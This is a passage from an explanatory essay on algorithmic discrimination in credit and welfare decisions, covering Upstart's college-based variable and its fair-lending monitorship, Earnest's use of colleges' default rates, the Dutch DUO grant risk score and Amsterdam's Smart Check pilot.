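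In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of this variable. According to Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart, the Center requested online quotes for refinancing $30,000 of student debt and changed only the college of a hypothetical 24-year-old. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a New York University graduate.

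Upstart replied that about half of the differences arose because its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed between requests. The Center disputes this. Even by Upstart's account, the Howard graduate would pay roughly $1,750 more.

In July the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020) and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, told Upstart in a letter that its model probably broke the credit and housing discrimination laws. They noted that average test scores differ by race, and that more than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half of Upstart's ranking. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because if "bottom half" means the lower four groups, it also included about 88 per cent of all the colleges on the Senate list.

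Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical "traditional" credit model and reported that in 2018 its approval rate for Black applicants was 28 per cent higher and their interest rates were 17 per cent lower. The senators' review objected that Upstart should have compared Black applicants with similar white applicants. Upstart's comparison shows that its model could widen access to credit. But a lender can approve more people in every group and still leave Black applicants further behind white ones, and a new model can pass Upstart's test merely by being no worse than an old one.

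Upstart changed the variable before any outside testing began. It now groups colleges by their graduates' average income, and adjusts that income for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one minority group. For example, if graduates of these minority colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority college whose graduates average $44,000 is 10 per cent above the average for minority colleges. Upstart would therefore treat it like a non-minority college whose graduates average $55,000.

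This resembles Johnson and colleagues' correction for a suspect variable, except that Upstart applies it to colleges instead of people. Upstart therefore doesn't need to know an applicant's race, but the adjustment is imprecise because it treats everyone from the same college alike. It benefits a white graduate of a mostly Black college but not a Black graduate of New York University.

### What the monitor found

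In December 2020 the two organisations and Upstart agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the monitor was to look for adverse effects on protected groups and for less discriminatory practices that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The parties later disagreed about what that phrase required.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) compared approval rates across groups. Upstart had no records of applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and places of residence. This meant using place of residence, the textbook example of a suspect variable, to test the other variables. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by the rate for a comparison group. For example, if a lender approves 50 per cent of white applicants and 43 per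 cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.86. The monitor considered a disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90. Only Black applicants fell below that threshold, and the monitor did not publish their exact ratio.

The monitor deliberately did not control for creditworthiness. By comparing only applicants with the same risk score, it would have assumed that the score was justified, when another score might predict just as accurately with a smaller gap. This is the same concern as included-variable bias, applied to a whole model.

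The monitor found much less when it searched for proxies. It defined a close proxy as a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because of its correlation with a protected attribute, and found no single input that seemed likely to be one. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but they also seemed to predict repayment for other reasons. The monitor couldn't check the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, so it did not rule out proxies altogether.

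The college variable therefore stayed in the model. The monitor tested only the changed version, so nobody knows whether Upstart's changes to the variable had narrowed the approval gap. In a statement quoted by National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*), Upstart blamed "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". Those inequities may well cause much of the gap, but that doesn't establish whether a different model could reduce it.

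### How much accuracy to give up

Relman Colfax (2022) looked for such a model by trying different combinations of variables and training settings. It examined two candidates closely, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's own model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
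| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor capped the increase in error at 10 points, so it would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart had already updated its model by then, and the monitor instead advised the company to apply the same method to future versions.

Upstart rejected the 10-point limit. Suppose a model's error ranges from 90 to 110 depending on which borrowers are in the test, and an alternative's error is 3 points higher on every set of borrowers. Upstart would compare the two on the same borrowers and find the alternative consistently worse. The monitor would accept the alternative, because its average error of 103 is within the range Upstart already tolerates from its own model.

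Upstart's method is better at detecting whether a loss exists, but it doesn't show whether the loss matters. The monitor had some evidence on that question from an experiment in which an alternative model did 8.9 points worse than the baseline on borrowers from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from the following months. However, the monitor had used some of the later data to decide which variables to drop, so this was not a fully independent test. Model 2 also did about as well as Upstart's model at predicting default alone.

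The 3.6 per cent fall in expected profit is harder to dismiss because Upstart depends on outside investors who can take their money elsewhere, though Upstart itself would earn more in fees from the extra loans. The monitor discounts the fall because the calculation assumes that Upstart's model predicts every loan correctly, which it doesn't.

Relman Colfax (2024) reports that by the end of the monitorship, Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but Upstart and the monitor had still not resolved their disagreement over accuracy. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the original model's accuracy exactly, lenders may rarely if ever adopt one. A lender trains its model to score as well as possible on a chosen measure, so almost any alternative will look slightly worse on that measure. Fagan's example avoids this difficulty because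 its two lending models predict equally well, but any real search for a fairer model is likely to face it.

### Earnest and the college's default rate

The student lender Earnest used another fact about the applicant's college, its cohort default rate. The US Department of Education publishes this figure, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the rate contributed to applicants' scores in Earnest's refinancing model until 13 September 2017. A borrower who had never missed a payment could therefore pay more because other former students of her college had defaulted. Staff had chosen the variables and weights that they expected to predict default.

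The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The settlement gives no figure for the disparity. Earnest denied the allegations but settled for $2.5 million, so no court ruled on the variable. The settlement also covered other claims, including one about a rule that automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card.

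Officials had objected to lenders' use of colleges' default rates long before. Relman Colfax recounts that New York's attorney general compared the practice to redlining in 2007 and that a federal bank regulator barred the lender Sallie Mae from using the rates in 2014. The objections combine both grounds for suspicion. Other students' defaults do not themselves affect whether an applicant will repay, and minority students are concentrated at colleges with high default rates, partly because of unequal access to education.

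Earnest's later lending shows that a sizeable gap in approval rates can remain after a lender drops the default rate from its model. In a 2020 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, Earnest said that type of degree was now the only educational information in its main refinancing model. It had approved 64.2 per cent of applicants from colleges with many minority students and 73.5 per cent of other applicants, a ratio of 0.87. It attributed the difference to applicants' incomes and credit records. These figures compare colleges rather than races, and without matching figures from before September 2017 they can't show how much the default rate had added to the gap.

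The letter also shows why outside investigations are useful. Earnest told the senators that its compliance team tested lending decisions involving human judgement for signs of discrimination, but the Attorney General alleged that it had failed to do any such testing.

The settlement bars Earnest from using default rates or school rankings in any model. It does not mention graduates' average income, the measure Upstart uses. Earnest could presumably adopt that measure if it passed the annual fair lending tests the settlement requires. The two lenders face different rules for similar information because of what each agreed to after a complaint. Nobody has compared how well these measures predict repayment or how large a racial gap each creates.

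### Dutch student grants

The Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students who claimed a grant for living away from their parents really lived at the address they had given. It gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, and staff used the score and further instructions to choose whom to investigate. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, lists the score's three inputs as type of education, age and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. The system applied fixed rules and did not learn from data.

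In June 2023, the broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Investico reported, after asking lawyers about their cases, that 97 per cent of students who went to court over the grant had a migration background. The minister called the finding very worrying in the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2023). The figure is a good reason to investigate but a poor measure of bias in the score. It leaves out everyone who accepted a penalty without suing, and it cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of later decisions about whom to visit and penalise.

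Migration background was not among the inputs, but the score could still reflect it, for instance if DUO checked vocational students more often and they were more likely to have such a background. PwC, the consultancy the ministry hired to investigate, first compared neighbourhoods and found that DUO had checked students more often if they lived in areas with many residents of migrant origin (Dutch Ministry of Education, 2024). This evidence was indirect, because a student in such an area may not have a migration background. DUO then obtained figures on students' own origins from the national statistics office for five years between 2014 and 2022 (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). The office supplied only totals for groups of students, which protects privacy but still allows selection rates to be compared. In May 2024, members of parliament who questioned the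 minister about the new research said that it had found bias against students of non-European origin throughout the process (Dijkgraaf, 2024).

In March 2024, the minister concluded that the checks amounted to indirect discrimination, and apologised. The Dutch Ministry of Education admitted that the process had been set up without a sound basis. The Dutch data protection authority later found no objective justification for the three criteria and held that DUO's use of the data was unlawful, Computable reports.

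Both decisions were based on the missing justification, much as *Griggs* was. DUO had not established that age or distance helps to predict false claims, although it is quite plausible that they do. An agency might have been able to defend the disparity, but it was unlawful because DUO had no evidence to offer.

DUO stopped using the risk model as soon as the press reports appeared. In November 2024 the government decided to reverse all financial measures that followed from risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, as the Dutch Ministry of Education confirmed in April 2026. The reversal applies regardless of a student's origin, so students don't have to prove that bias caused their check. It can't undo the experience of an unjustified home visit, and it presumably also benefits some students who did claim the grant wrongly.

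### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures by first testing its system, Smart Check, which estimated which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city trained it on past applications and gave it 15 pieces of information about each new one, all "non-sensitive" according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city classed age, nationality and country of birth as sensitive, so they were not inputs, but it used them to test the results for bias.

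An early version of the city's model unfairly singled out migrants and men even though it left out the suspect covariates, so the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. This can offset a bias in old records, for instance if caseworkers had investigated migrants more readily than others. But it works only if the city judges the size of that bias correctly and new applicants resemble past ones. If the city corrects too much, the model will flag too many people in the other group.

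Before the pilot, the city stated in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it identified applications worth investigating better than a member of staff could.

The pilot on live applications contradicted this. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported an investigation of the project, reports that some biases remained, including one against women. The Digital Speaker reports that the model now also singled out Dutch nationals, reversing the earlier bias against migrants. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* together obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot. MIT Technology Review reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

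The critics of Upstart and Earnest could blame a single variable, but Amsterdam had already removed the sensitive variables from its model, and the remaining bias came from how the model combined the rest. The city could not tell from classifying inputs in advance which groups the finished model would treat worse, and correcting the model for one group did not protect another.

The decision to stop was also easier than the one Upstart faced. Upstart and its monitor argued over how much accuracy to give up for smaller disparities, but Amsterdam's system didn't work, so stopping it sacrificed no useful accuracy. Deciding what should replace it is harder. Caseworkers still have to choose which applications to investigate, and the city found in its own analysis before the pilot that their choices had treated groups less equally than the model did on almost every characteristic examined.
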